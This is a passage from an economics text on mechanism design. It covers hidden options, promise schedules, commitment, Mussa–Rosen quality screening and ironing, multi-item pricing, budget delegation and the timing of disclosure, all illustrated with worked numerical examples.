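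Her private information about the direction is right 75% of the time. If she follows it, a reform of size d is worth 0.75d − 0.25d = 0.5d to her and 0.5d − 0.8d = −0.3d to the civil servant, so she always wants the largest reform she can get. The fight sets the floor at −1, far below −0.3, so the floor never matters and the complete-information curve is −0.3T. The curve falls throughout because a more capable civil servant has to put up with more change.

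This conflict depends on how well informed she is, and the break-even accuracy is 90%. If her information were right 95% of the time, a reform of size d would be worth 0.9d to her and 0.1d to him. The curve would then rise, and he would willingly tell her everything he knew how to do.

Let the two possible types be 0.25 and 1, with equal probability. Their points on the curve are −0.075 and −0.3, so the capable civil servant would claim to know only how to carry out small reforms. The politician therefore has to make the same promise to both types.

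To push the weaker type below −0.075, she sometimes replaces his small reform with a fight. This lowers his payoff by 0.925 and hers by 0.625, so she loses about 0.68 for each unit she takes from him. To leave the capable type better off than −0.3, she sometimes keeps the status quo instead of his large reform. This raises his payoff by 0.3 and lowers hers by 0.5, so she loses about 1.67 for each unit she gives him. If the two types are equally likely, she prefers to lower the weaker type's payoff and promises both types −0.3. She would prefer to promise both −0.075 only if the weaker type were more than 71% likely.

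The capable civil servant carries out the full reform every time. The weaker one faces a fight with probability 0.225/0.925, or about 24%, and otherwise carries out his small reform. The politician gets 0.5 from the capable type and −0.027 from the weaker one, an average of about 0.236. If she promised both types −0.075, she would get only 0.125 from each.

Her commitment is unusually hard to keep here. The weaker civil servant has told her the truth and offered everything he has, and she still fights him about a quarter of the time. With him, she would have done better to leave things as they were. An outsider would see pointless hostility, but she has to fight him to keep the capable one from copying him.

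### Cheaper punishments and better-timed reforms

The politician can also punish the weaker type by ordering his reform in the direction she thinks is wrong. This lowers both payoffs by 0.25, so she loses 1 for each unit she takes from him. By fighting she loses only about 0.68 per unit, so fighting is better. If a fight cost her 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two punishments would be equally good, and above 0.8 the wrong reform would be better. Gan and Li have her fight whatever the cost, so their description needs an upper limit on that cost. Above the limit, the promise of −0.3 would still be best, but to keep it she would have to order the wrong reform for the weaker civil servant 90% of the time, which is hard to imagine any politician doing.

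Surprisingly, in their general solution the politician reforms most often with civil servants of middling ability. Showing this requires a third type. Suppose that half of all civil servants can carry out reforms of size 0.5, a quarter can manage 0.25, and a quarter can manage 1. The same calculation gives a common promise of −0.15, which is the middle type's point on the curve. The politician always reforms with the middle type, fights the weakest about 8% of the time, and keeps the status quo with the most capable half the time.

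In that example she gains no more from the most capable civil servant than from the middle one, because a 50% chance of a reform of size 1 and a certain reform of size 0.5 are both worth 0.25 to her. This changes if the quality of her information varies. Suppose she is right 90% of the time in half of all cases and 60% of the time in the other half. She is still right 75% of the time overall, and the complete-information curve is still −0.3T. But she can now reserve large reforms for the clear cases, where a reform of size 1 gives her 0.8 and the civil servant exactly 0. In the unclear cases it gives her 0.2 and him −0.6.

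With the original two types equally likely, each unit of utility she gives the capable civil servant by dropping reforms in unclear cases now lowers her payoff by only a third of a unit, down from 1.67. Taking a unit from the weaker type by fighting him in unclear cases still lowers it by about 0.65. The best common promise therefore rises from −0.3 to −0.075. She never fights the weaker civil servant. With the capable one, she reforms in every clear case and a quarter of the unclear ones, for a payoff of 0.425. Her average payoff across the two types is 0.275.

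Both versions have the same curve and the same odds, but the promises are at opposite ends of the band. Only the shape of V has changed, because the politician can now make better use of a large reform when she doesn't carry it out every time.

Her new plan is also harder for the civil servant to check, because he can see whether she reforms but not whether a case was clear to her. She still gains a little from reforming in unclear cases, so she would like to reform in those too, and could claim to have been sure. She could solve this by promising a number of reforms in advance, such as five cases out of eight. He could count them, and he wouldn't need to see her information, because she does best by using them on the clear cases first.

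## How the answer changes with beliefs, abilities and the principal's fallback

In the worked cases the principal knew which options each type could have, what every outcome was worth to both sides, and the probability of each type. A real board or regulator would be guessing at much of this. The options and payoffs determine the complete-information curve, which determines the band and the places where the schedule may have to go flat. The principal needs the probabilities only to set the level of each flat segment.

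A principal who has no idea what the agent might be hiding can still announce a truthful rule. For each selection from the designs he shows her, she works out what he would get if she knew he had only that selection, and she promises him the largest of these amounts. Showing another design only adds selections, so it never lowers the promise. If the only possible selections are the smaller types, this rule gives the upper limit of the band. The rule can serve her badly, as in the engineer's firm, where it promises 4 after either report and she ends up with the rebuild every time.

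### What she can rule out without knowing the odds

Flattening a schedule, as in Gan and Li's proof, never lowers the principal's payoff from any type, so it can't lower her average payoff, whatever she believes about the types. In textbook pricing problems, by contrast, whether flattening helps her depends on how common each type is.

*Undominated mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2025) defines terms for comparing mechanisms when the designer can't assign probabilities to the possible scenarios. One mechanism *dominates* another if it is at least as good for her in every scenario she finds plausible and better in at least one. A mechanism is *undominated* if no other mechanism available to her dominates it.

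In the five-type example, where the curve is 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, every undominated schedule has the form

1, x, x, the larger of 3 and x, 5, for some x from 2 to 4.

To see why, take any truthful schedule in the band. It promises type 2 some amount a and type 3 some amount b, with a no larger than b. For any x between a and b, moving type 2 up to x and type 3 down to x brings both closer to the curve. Type 4 can then be promised 3, or x if x is larger, and no type's promise moves further from the curve. Within the family, a higher x is better for the principal with type 2 and worse with type 3, so no member dominates another. She now has to choose one number instead of five promises, and the argument so far uses no probabilities.

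Gan and Li prove in general that the undominated schedules are exactly those their theorem describes, which at each point either follow the curve or are flat. Flattening any other schedule produces one that dominates it. Conversely, for each schedule of this form, they construct beliefs that make it the best one. These beliefs are rather artificial, since they give no probability to any type on a flat segment.

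A flat segment qualifies only if the principal wouldn't rather promise less to the type at its lower end or more to the type at its upper end. For example, a single promise of 2.7 to everyone is flat throughout, but it is dominated because she would gain by lowering type 1's promise to 1.

The level x is still not fixed. It was 2.4 when type 3 was the common type and 3.625 when type 2 was. Even the probabilities and the curve together don't determine it, as the politician's two problems showed. Gan and Li prove that for any given curve and probabilities, every schedule of the right form is optimal for some collection of choice sets.

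Partial knowledge narrows the range of undominated prices. In a 2024 draft of their paper, Börgers and colleagues consider a seller with one object and one buyer, whose value for it lies between 0 and 1. If the seller knows only the range of possible values, every posted price and every random price is undominated. If she also knows that the chance of the buyer's value being below v is either v or v², a price p earns on average p(1 − p) in the first case and p(1 − p²) in the second. The best prices are 0.5 and about 0.577, so she can discard any price outside that interval.

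The same reasoning works for promises. If the principal is sure only that type 3 is between one and four times as likely as type 2, and losses are squared, she can discard every x below 2.4 or above 3.

If she can't say even that much, she needs some other criterion to pick x. Börgers and colleagues suggest applying one as a second stage, after she has thrown out the dominated mechanisms. If she wants to minimise her largest possible regret, measured against what she would earn if she knew the type, then with squared losses she would choose x = 3, and her regret would never exceed 1. She still needs the first stage, because the schedule 1.5, 3, 3, 3, 5 has the same worst case but is worse, since it needlessly gives type 1 too much.

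Under Guo and Shmaya's rule for choosing projects, seeing more than two projects doesn't lower the principal's worst-case regret. But she never does worse by seeing more, and she sometimes does better, because a third project can let her keep the same promise while giving up less.

### When agents can do more

Gan and Li prove that the principal can't lose on average when some agents acquire new technologies, even if the enlarged sets are no longer nested. She can use the truthful rule described earlier, which promises each agent what the largest original type within his new set used to get.

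We still need to check that the principal does at least as well as before. An agent who now has everything some higher type used to have will get that type's promise, which would hurt her if she earned less from the higher type. But she can always choose a best schedule in which her payoff never falls as the type rises. If it did fall from one type to a higher one, she could give the higher type the lower type's promise and earn at least as much from him as from the lower type, because his set is larger. Any technologies the agent has beyond the higher type's old set cannot lower her payoff from keeping the promise. In the five-type example, the best schedule gives her 0, 12.44, 26.84, 32 and 48 from the five types.

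She needs commitment for this. In the engineer's firm, the rebuild is worth 4 to the engineer and 2 to the principal, and the kit is worth 1 to him and 5 to her. Suppose engineers used to know either nothing or the kit, and those who know the kit have now also learned the rebuild. If she picks her favourite from whatever they show her, they will hide the kit, and her payoff from them will fall from 5 to 2. Under the rule above, an engineer who shows only the rebuild is promised 0, because every original type with anything to offer had the kit. So engineers who know both designs show both and get 1, and she still builds the kit.

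It follows that she also gains when abler types become more common. The agents may not. Take types 2 and 3 of the five-type example on their own, with curve values of 4 and 2, and let q be the probability of the abler one. The common promise is the weighted average

4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q,

which falls from 3.5 to 2.5 as q rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Her average payoff rises from 17.25 to 23.25. Both types lose, including the weaker one, whose own abilities haven't changed at all. An engineer could reasonably resent a training course that only his colleagues attended.

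If the curve values were 2 and 4 instead, the principal would follow the curve, each type would receive the payoff he was promised, and the agents' average payoff would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. So the effect on agents depends on whether they like the way the principal prefers to use the new options.

If the schedule stays fixed, an agent never loses by learning a new technology, because his promised utility never falls as his set of technologies grows. He can lose if the principal revises the schedule for an abler population. On a flat segment of the schedule he doesn't gain from learning either, which matters if finding new designs takes effort. The one-shot model takes each agent's technologies as given, and Guo and Shmaya leave effort spent on discovering projects to future work.

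### When the principal can do more on her own

The floor depends on the principal's default set, the technologies she can use if the agent shows her nothing. Gan and Li compare a smaller default set with a larger one while keeping every type's full set of technologies fixed.

A larger default set can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged. Any schedule that was truthful with the smaller set is still truthful, and the principal can still deliver it, so she can't be worse off.

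The effect on the agent is the opposite. With the five types' original probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the best schedule with a floor of 0 was 1, 2.4, 2.4, 3, 5. Now suppose the principal loses direct control of some of her default options, so that she can't push the agent below 2.5 without his help. All five types can still supply those options, so their choice sets don't change, but each type can now get 2.5 by showing nothing.

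The best schedule becomes 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 5. Her loss rises from 0.32 to

0.2 × 1.5² + 0.1 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.775.

The complete-information curve is now 2.5, 4, 2.5, 3, 5, because types 1 and 3 must get at least the floor. An easy mistake is to average the new values for types 2 and 3, which gives (0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.5)/0.5 = 2.8, and promise both types that amount. The loss is then 0.85.

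Averaging gave the right answer before only because each curve value was the peak of the principal's payoff from that type. Type 3's curve value is now 2.5, but her payoff from him still peaks at 2. She should keep using the original V and treat the floor as a limit on her choice. Since V is concave, when the number of types is finite she can find the new best schedule by taking the old one and raising only the promises below the new floor up to the floor.

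The shortcut also shows which types lose when the principal's fallback is stronger. In this example, a floor from 0 to 1 makes no difference to any type. As the floor rises further, type 1 gains first, then types 2 and 3, and type 5 gains nothing until the floor passes 5. Conversely, a larger default set leaves every type with the same promise or a lower one. If there are several best schedules, this holds for a suitable choice among them. Gan and Li state the inequality as strict, but their argument proves only the weak version, and types 4 and 5 in the example keep what they had.

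The comparison doesn't cover every way a principal might become more self-reliant. If she hires a consultant who finds a design that none of her agents knew, every type's choice set also grows. The curve itself may then move, and an agent could gain.

### What tempts her to break a flat promise

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies an agent who decides which pieces of evidence to show and always wants the largest possible reward. Under natural conditions, a principal who sets the reward after seeing the evidence reaches the same outcome as one who committed in advance. With hidden options, by contrast, commitment can benefit the principal a great deal, as it did in the five-type example.

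Once the agent has shown the principal what he has, she would almost always prefer to give him something other than a flat promise. She promised 2.4 to both type 2 and type 3, but she would now like to give 4 to type 2 and 2 to type 3. Type 3 will complain if she breaks her promise, because she gains at his expense, whereas type 2 would gain along with her. The board that turns down a profitable plan 40% of the time is in the same position as the principal facing type 2, so probably no one in the boardroom would argue for keeping the rule.

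But if she gives type 2 his 4, types 3 and 4 will pose as type 2. To stop them, she has to promise them 4 as well, which moves the schedule to the upper limit of the band. If she can refuse type 2 but can't resist cutting type 3 back to 2, type 2 can have no more than 2 either, and the schedule moves to the lower limit.

| What she can commit to | Average payoff, type 3 common | Average payoff, type 2 common |
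|---|---|---|
| Any promise | 24.78 | 19.31 |
| Giving less than she would like, but never more | 24.70 | 17.30 |
| Giving more than she would like, but never less | 23.40 | 19.20 |
| Neither | 18.60 | 16.80 |

The columns use the two sets of probabilities from the original example. When type 3 is common, the principal gets nearly as much as she could hope for if she can commit only to saying no. When type 2 is common, saying no hurts her because she has to do it so often, and being able to commit to generosity helps her much more. Either kind of commitment does better than none. But Guo and Shmaya's principal gains nothing from seeing several projects if she can commit only to saying no. So which kind of commitment matters more depends on the problem.

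Workers have long had reason to doubt such promises. In *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, Carmichael and MacLeod note that people paid by the piece ought to welcome techniques that raise their output. In practice, firms cut the piece rate when workers earn too much, so workers restrict output and keep good ideas to themselves. Carmichael and MacLeod argue that this is inevitable in a competitive environment.

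The Lancashire cotton mills seem to have escaped it. According to *When Piece Rates Work*, workers and firms there negotiated lists of standard rates that gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques. Firms didn't cut the rates, and workers didn't hold back effort. Community standards enforced the lists, and both sides had reasons to limit competition. The mills are an imperfect test of Gan and Li's model, because workers also chose their effort and the lists shared gains instead of holding pay flat. But they suggest that a promise is safer when it doesn't depend on one employer's word.

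Repeated dealings with agents can take the place of formal commitment. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, treat the principal's power to commit as a matter of degree and then derive it from an infinitely repeated game. The agent gives the principal advice that she can't verify. When his bias is small, her best rule is to let him make any decision below a threshold.

A random rule is harder to enforce, because no single rejection shows that the principal has cheated. Guo and Shmaya answer that outsiders can check her record statistically, and that the earlier cases needn't involve the same agent or even similar projects. Forming beliefs about which projects an agent might have does require similar cases. A firm that handles many unrelated proposals could therefore earn a reputation for keeping its promises long before it had the data to choose the best promises.

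## When a promise is worth more to some types than to others

In the hidden-options problems so far, a promise was worth the same to anyone who could claim it. This is no longer true when tastes are hidden, because a deal that barely satisfies one customer may be a bargain for another.

The standard example is a pricing problem that Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen published in 1978. A seller can make a product of any quality q at a cost of q²/2. A buyer of type x values that product at xq and pays a price t, so his payoff is xq − t. He knows x, but the seller knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer can decline to buy and get a payoff of 0. He can also claim to be any type, because the seller cannot observe x.

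### Treating the buyer like the engineer

If the seller knew the buyer's type x, she would make quality x, because beyond that point extra quality costs her more than it is worth to him. She would charge him its full value, x², and make a profit of x²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Every buyer would get a payoff of 0, so the complete-information curve is flat.

Now suppose the seller doesn't know x and applies the rule for hidden options. A schedule that promises 0 to everyone satisfies the rule, because it never falls and meets the floor of 0. The best way to deliver it is to sell quality x at price x² to whoever reports x. She seems to earn 1/6 without knowing anything about the buyer.

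In fact every buyer underreports his type. A buyer of type x who reports y pays y² for quality y, so his payoff is xy − y², which is largest at y = x/2. A buyer of type 0.8 therefore reports 0.4 and pays 0.16 for quality he values at 0.32, leaving him a surplus of 0.16. The seller earns x²/8 from type x instead of x²/2. Her average profit is 1/24, a quarter of what she expected.

When type x reports y under any menu, he gets

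xq(y) − t(y) = U(y) + (x − y)q(y).

An engineer who posed as a smaller type would get only the first term. The buyer also gets the second, because each unit of quality is worth x − y more to him than to the type he is imitating.

### Testing a promise

A principal can choose promises first and decide how to deliver them later if each outcome she might deliver after a report is worth the same to every type that could make that report. If an outcome is worth more to a type that misreports than to the type that reports truthfully, a promise schedule that never falls may not induce truthful reporting. If it is worth less to the misreporting type, such a schedule still induces truthful reporting, but requiring that promises never fall may be stricter than necessary.

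Whether a promise is worth the same to every type can depend on how it is kept. The buyer's extra term is zero when the quality is zero, so a gift of money is worth the same to every buyer. Similarly, the civil servants who disliked change each lost 0.8 for every unit of reform. Suppose a more capable one loses only 0.6. A reform of size 0.25 that gives the weaker civil servant −0.075 would then give the capable one −0.025. If the politician promised both of them −0.075 and kept the weaker one's promise with that reform, the capable one would pose as him. Leaving things as they are gives both of them 0, so that outcome passes the test.

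A version of this difficulty returns in long relationships, when a person's type today helps to predict his type tomorrow.

### What truthful reporting requires

For the seller's menu to be truthful, no buyer can gain by posing as another:

U(x) ≥ U(y) + (x − y)q(y) for all x and y.

For each type y, the right-hand side plots as a straight line with slope q(y) that meets U at y. The condition means that U never drops below any of these lines. Since U also meets each line, it is their upper edge. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always *convex*, meaning that its slope never falls.

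Take x above y, and use the condition a second time with the two types swapped. Together the two inequalities give

q(y) ≤ (U(x) − U(y))/(x − y) ≤ q(x).

So quality never falls as the type rises. As x approaches y, the fraction in the middle becomes the slope of U, and the two qualities squeeze it to q(y), except at types where quality jumps. Adding up the slopes gives the *envelope formula*:

U(x) = U(0) + ∫ from 0 to x of q(z) dz.

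Conversely, if U is convex and the seller sets each buyer's quality equal to the slope of U at that buyer's type, no buyer gains by misreporting their type, because a convex curve never drops below its tangent lines.

The promise schedule therefore fixes the quality, and the price is then xq(x) − U(x), so the seller has only one way to keep a given schedule of promises. The engineer's employer, by contrast, could keep a promise of 3 with a lottery over the rebuild or with a mixture of two designs.

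The formula also gives the information rent. A buyer gets more utility than the type just below him, and the gap grows with the quality that the lower type receives. If the seller improves the product she sells to less keen buyers, she must therefore lower the price for all keener buyers.

### The best menu

To see how much this costs her, suppose she raises quality slightly for buyers near type z. U becomes steeper at z, so it rises for everyone above z, who make up a share 1 − z of all buyers. Adding up over all types, the average payoff she leaves to buyers is U(0) + ∫ (1 − x)q(x) dx. She sets U(0) = 0, and her average profit is

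∫ [xq − q²/2 − (1 − x)q] dx = ∫ [(2x − 1)q − q²/2] dx.

The number 2x − 1 is the buyer's *virtual value*, which is the value to him of a unit of quality minus the rent that unit gives the types above him. For a general population, it is x − (1 − F(x))/f(x), where F(x) is the share of buyers below x and f(x) is the density of buyers at x.

The seller can now choose quality separately for each type. Above x = 1/2 the best choice is q = 2x − 1, and below that she sells nothing. Quality never falls as x rises, so this schedule is allowed. The promise schedule is U = (x − 1/2)² above x = 1/2 and zero below, and she can deliver it by posting a price list on which quality q costs q/2 + q²/4.

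| Buyer's type | Quality if she knew the type | Her profit if she knew it | Quality he buys | Price | His payoff | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The seller's average profit from the best menu is 1/12, which is half of what she would earn if she knew each buyer's type and twice what she earns from the mistaken menu. Both menus create the same average total gain, 1/8, but her share of it rises from one third under the mistaken menu to two thirds under the best one.

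The buyer who values quality most gets the quality the seller would have sold him had she known his type, because there is no higher type whose rent would rise when his product improves. Every other buyer gets lower quality than he would have under full information. Rochet and Stole, in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, point out that the same solution covers a firm that sells quantities of a standard product to buyers who value each extra unit less than the last.

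The proof that the principal loses nothing by delivering each promise in the way most profitable to her fails in this problem. A buyer of type 0.75 pays 0.3125 for quality 0.5, which leaves him a payoff of 0.0625. The seller could give him the same payoff by selling him quality 0.75 for 0.50, and she would earn 0.031 more from him. But every buyer between 0.75 and 1 would then prefer this offer to his own, and her average profit would fall from 0.0833 to 0.0807.

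A seller who offers one product instead of a long price list can still earn eight ninths of the maximum. The best single product has quality 2/3 and a price of 4/9. It sells to the third of buyers who value quality most and earns 2/27.

### Ironing

The virtual value rose steadily with the type because the buyers were spread evenly. In other populations it can fall, and the seller then can't set each type's quality from that type's virtual value alone.

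Suppose there are only three types of buyer, who value a unit of quality at 3, 4 and 5, and have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With a finite list of types, the virtual value is the buyer's value minus the gap to the next type, multiplied by the probability of all higher types and divided by his own. This gives

3 − 0.5/0.5 = 2, then 4 − 0.4/0.1 = 0, and 5 for the top type.

The seller would like to sell qualities 2, 0 and 5, but quality can't fall as the type rises. So she merges the first two types and gives both the weighted average, (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0)/0.6, or about 1.67, a step called *ironing*. With quadratic costs, the arithmetic is the same as for merging neighbouring types whose promises were out of order, except that virtual values replace the complete-information curve.

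If the probabilities are instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the virtual values are 0.67, 2.67 and 5. These increase with type, so the best menu gives each type its own quality. The next table compares this menu with the ironed one.

| | Separate qualities (0.67, 2.67, 5) | Ironed qualities (1.67, 1.67, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the buyer with value 3 | 1.78 | 3.61 |
| Profit from the buyer with value 4 | 6.44 | 3.61 |
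| Profit from the buyer with value 5 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| Average with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 5.20 | 5.83 |
| Average with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 6.13 | 5.83 |

Ironing earns the seller more from the first buyer and less from the second, so she needs to know how common each is to tell whether ironing is worthwhile. With hidden options, the principal could use the right kind of flattening without knowing the probabilities of the types. Gan and Li attribute the difference to what is being maximised. Their principal's objective uses her actual payoff from each type, which doesn't depend on the probabilities, whereas the seller's uses virtual values, which do.

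The flat part of the solution also differs between the two problems. The ironed menu sells the same quality to two types, but the buyers' payoffs keep rising, from 0 to 1.67 to 3.33. On a flat segment of promises, types get the same payoff and the outcome changes from type to type. Gan and Li's principal follows the complete-information curve wherever she doesn't flatten, while the seller sells too little quality to every type below the top, even when no ironing is needed.

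The same simplification works in both problems. With 100 types of buyer, there are 9,900 ways for one type to pose as another, but Rochet and Stole show that the seller usually needs to check only the 99 in which a buyer poses as the type just below him. This is because the types can be ranked in a single order, and a keener buyer always values extra quality more.

### One item and several items

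The pricing problem becomes simpler if the seller has a single item that costs her nothing. Let q now be the probability that the buyer gets it. U is still convex with slope q, which must lie between 0 and 1 because q is a probability. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) describes the possible schedules as the convex curves that have slopes in this range and lie between a lower and an upper curve. The lower curve is what the buyer could get elsewhere, and the upper curve is what he would get if the item were free.

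With types spread evenly from 0 to 1 and U(0) = 0, the average revenue is

∫ (xU′ − U) dx = U(1) − 2 ∫ U dx.

This is linear in U, so a schedule that is the average of two others earns the average of their revenues. Suppose the seller offers the item for certain at 0.6 and a half chance of it at 0.2. Buyers between 0.4 and 0.8 take the half chance, and those above 0.8 buy the item for certain. The buyer's payoff under this menu is the average of his payoffs under posted prices of 0.4 and 0.8. Those prices earn 0.24 and 0.16, and the menu earns 0.20. Every menu is an average of posted prices in this way, so none earns more than the best posted price, 0.5, which earns 0.25.

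The conditions carry over to several items nearly unchanged. In *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014) study a buyer whose value for a set of items is the sum of her values for each. A menu is truthful exactly when U is convex and its slope in each item's value, which is the probability that the buyer gets that item, lies between 0 and 1. Revenue is still linear in U.

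The solutions, however, are much more complicated. If the values of two items are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the seller earns 0.5 by pricing each item at 0.5. She earns about 0.544 by selling the items only as a pair, for about 0.82. The best menu offers either item at 2/3 or both at about 0.86, and earns about 0.549.

Daskalakis and colleagues also solve a two-item case where one value is spread evenly from 4 to 16 and the other, independently, from 4 to 7. The best menu offers both items for 12, or the second item and a half chance of the first for 8. It earns about 9.78 on average, compared with at most 9.63 from selling only the pair and 9.33 from selling the items separately. So with two items, a lottery can raise revenue even if their values are independent.

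They find that if item values are independent and uniformly distributed between c and c + 1, selling only the full bundle is best for any given number of items when c is large enough. But for any fixed c, it stops being best once there are enough items.

*Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) notes that when buyers have more than one value, an allocation that never falls as any value rises is no longer enough for incentive compatibility. Suppose the seller has two items but sells only the first, and gives it to each buyer with a probability equal to his value for the second. This rule meets that condition. A buyer with values 0.6 and 0.2 should then get the item with probability 0.2, and a buyer with values 0.5 and 0.9 should get it with probability 0.9. The extra 0.7 of probability is worth 0.42 to the first buyer and only 0.35 to the second, so whatever the seller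 charges for it, at least one of them will prefer the other's deal.

In 1998, Rochet and Choné extended the Mussa–Rosen problem to products with several qualities. U must still be convex, and its slopes still give the qualities. But as *Identification and Estimation of Multidimensional Screening* (2014) explains, their problem doesn't reduce to a simple formula like the one for the virtual value. Buyers' types no longer lie along a line, so the types each buyer will be tempted to imitate depend on the menu the seller chooses, and she can't tell in advance which they will be.

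Lahr and Niemeyer (2024) prove in *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening* that a seller with several items can say little about the best menu without detailed beliefs about the buyer. With one item, she needs to consider only posted prices. With two or more, she can change any truthful menu that the buyer is free to refuse by an arbitrarily small amount and get a menu that is the unique best one for some beliefs. By contrast, in the example of five nested types whose curve was 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, a principal with no beliefs could narrow her choice to a single number between 2 and 4.

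A seller's maximum revenue can fall when buyers value the items more. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a two-item example of this by Hart and Reny. By contrast, the principal is never worse off when agents with hidden options become more capable.

### When no money changes hands

Sometimes the principal can't use prices. Suppose head office can't fine a division manager or pay him a bonus. A manager of type x gets xa − a²/2 from a budget of a, so his favourite budget is x, which is worth x²/2 to him. His type is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Head office would like each division to spend 0.1 less than its manager wants.

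If he poses as type y, he gets U(y) + (x − y)a(y), as the buyer did with quality. So U is again convex, and its slope is the average budget. But head office can no longer adjust his payoff with a price, and it can never promise him more than x²/2. To give him less than a fixed budget with the same average would, it has to make the budget uncertain. A lottery with average a and variance s² is worth xa − a²/2 − s²/2 to him. The slope of U therefore fixes the average budget, and its height then fixes the variance, so once head office has chosen U, it again has nothing left to choose at delivery.

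Augias and Uhe show that the possible schedules in this kind of problem are convex curves between two limits. The upper limit is what the manager would get if he could choose freely, and the lower limit is what he can get without head office's agreement.

The best rule is to let the manager choose any budget up to 0.8. The managers who would like more than that have types from 0.8 to 1, or 0.9 on average, and head office wants them to spend 0.1 less, which is 0.8 on average. The schedule runs along its upper limit up to type 0.8 and is a straight line after that. With hidden options, the principal could ignore the limits on what she could deliver, but here the upper limit binds for four managers out of five.

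We can measure head office's loss by the squared distance between the actual budget and the one it would like. The average loss is about 0.083 if every manager gets the same budget, 0.01 if managers choose freely, and about 0.0087 if they choose freely up to the cap. Most of the improvement comes from letting managers use what they know, and the cap adds only a little.

The lower limit can bind too. Suppose a manager can always insist on last year's budget of 0.9. Any manager above 0.85 would then rather do that than accept 0.8. Head office does best to raise the cap to 0.9 for everyone, although this leaves it worse off than under the old rule. Allowing only budgets up to 0.8 or exactly 0.9 would be worse still. Augias and Uhe prove more generally that when the principal's and agent's preferred choices differ by a constant amount and the distribution of types is well behaved, a better fallback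 for the agent leads the principal to give him more discretion.

Choosing among a few separate alternatives gets complicated as quickly as selling several items does. Lahr and Niemeyer let the agent have any preferences over the alternatives, and let the principal offer him a menu of lotteries. With three alternatives, she never needs more than three lotteries on the menu. With four or more, almost any menu that lets him rule out the alternative he likes least could be best, depending on her goals and beliefs.

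A selection process can fail the test even when the prize is worth the same to everyone. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies applicants who can work to improve before they are judged. Suppose a place is worth 1 to every applicant, and the effort of raising his score from x to s lowers his payoff by (s − x)². If the rule admits anyone who scores 1, an applicant who starts at 0 gains nothing by working for a place, while one who starts at 0.5 gains 0.75.

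Adding x² to each applicant's payoff gives a convex function of x whose slope is twice the score he chooses, so the school again chooses a convex curve. Unlike the seller's revenue, the school's payoff isn't linear in that curve, because the school has no prices to work with. Augias and Perez-Richet still prove that a simple pass mark is best if the number of applicants doesn't rise with ability in the relevant range.

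For example, let the starting scores be spread evenly from −2 to 2, and let the school's payoff from each admitted applicant be his final score. The school benefits from admitting anyone above 0, but its best pass mark is 1. Applicants who start between 0 and 1 then raise their scores to 1, and the school's average payoff is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a pass mark of 0. The school could also get applicants who start above 1 to work harder by making admission uncertain and more likely at higher scores. But it would then reject some applicants who had improved, and fewer of the weaker ones would find the work worthwhile. These losses outweigh the gain.

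## When the private information is the date of a discovery

A principal sometimes knows what the agent may discover but not when. For example, head office expects a promising worker to be ready for a bigger job one day, but her manager will notice first, and he would rather keep her on his team. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) studies problems like this, where the agent's type is the date of the discovery.

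The horizon is infinite, and both parties discount the future at rate r. The principal starts with some options. At a random date a discovery adds new ones, and only the agent sees it. He can show it to her immediately, later or never, and nobody can use the new options until he does.

Let F₀(u) be the most the principal can get from the old options while giving the agent a payoff of u, and let F₁(u) be the most she can get once she has the new options as well. These are delivery values, and economists call their graphs *frontiers*. F₀ peaks at u₀ and F₁ at u₁. Curello and Sinander assume that u₁ is below u₀, so the principal's favourite use of the discovery leaves the agent worse off than her favourite old option did. Otherwise she could pick her favourite option at every stage, and he would have no reason to delay disclosing the discovery.

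Suppose an engineer looks after an old product that is worth 1 to him and 1 to the principal. If she stops making it, both get 0. One day he will find a new design worth 0.5 to him and 2 to her. She can reach every point on the lines joining these options by alternating between them. F₀(u) is therefore u for u from 0 to 1, while F₁ has slope 4 up to u = 0.5 and slope −2 after that.

### Two ways to hold back

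For each date t, a mechanism sets the flow payoff x(t) that the agent gets if he has not yet disclosed, and the payoff U(t) he is promised if he discloses at t. Payoffs are scaled so that a flow payoff of 1 forever is worth 1. Because F₁ is concave, the principal does best after a disclosure to hold the agent's flow payoff constant at U(t), which gives her F₁(U(t)).

The agent must not gain by waiting for a while:

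U(t) ≥ r ∫ from t to t+d of exp(−r(s−t)) x(s) ds + exp(−rd) U(t+d), for every delay d > 0.

He must not gain by staying silent for ever either:

U(t) ≥ r ∫ from t to ∞ of exp(−r(s−t)) x(s) ds.

The first constraint is the rule for hidden options in another form. Add up everything the agent collects from date 0 onwards if he discloses at t:

W(t) = r ∫ from 0 to t of exp(−rs) x(s) ds + exp(−rt) U(t).

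The constraint is that W never rises with t. An agent who discovers early can do everything a later discoverer can, so he is the higher type and his total promise must be at least as large.

### Exactly indifferent at every date

Curello and Sinander show in Proposition 0 that both constraints hold with equality in any undominated mechanism, so the agent is always indifferent between disclosing now, disclosing later and never disclosing.

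If the agent strictly prefers to disclose now, the principal can cut his promise slightly and he will still disclose, but the cut benefits her only when the promise is above u₁. Below u₁, both of them want it higher. The possibility of cutting the promise therefore doesn't by itself show that he must be indifferent.

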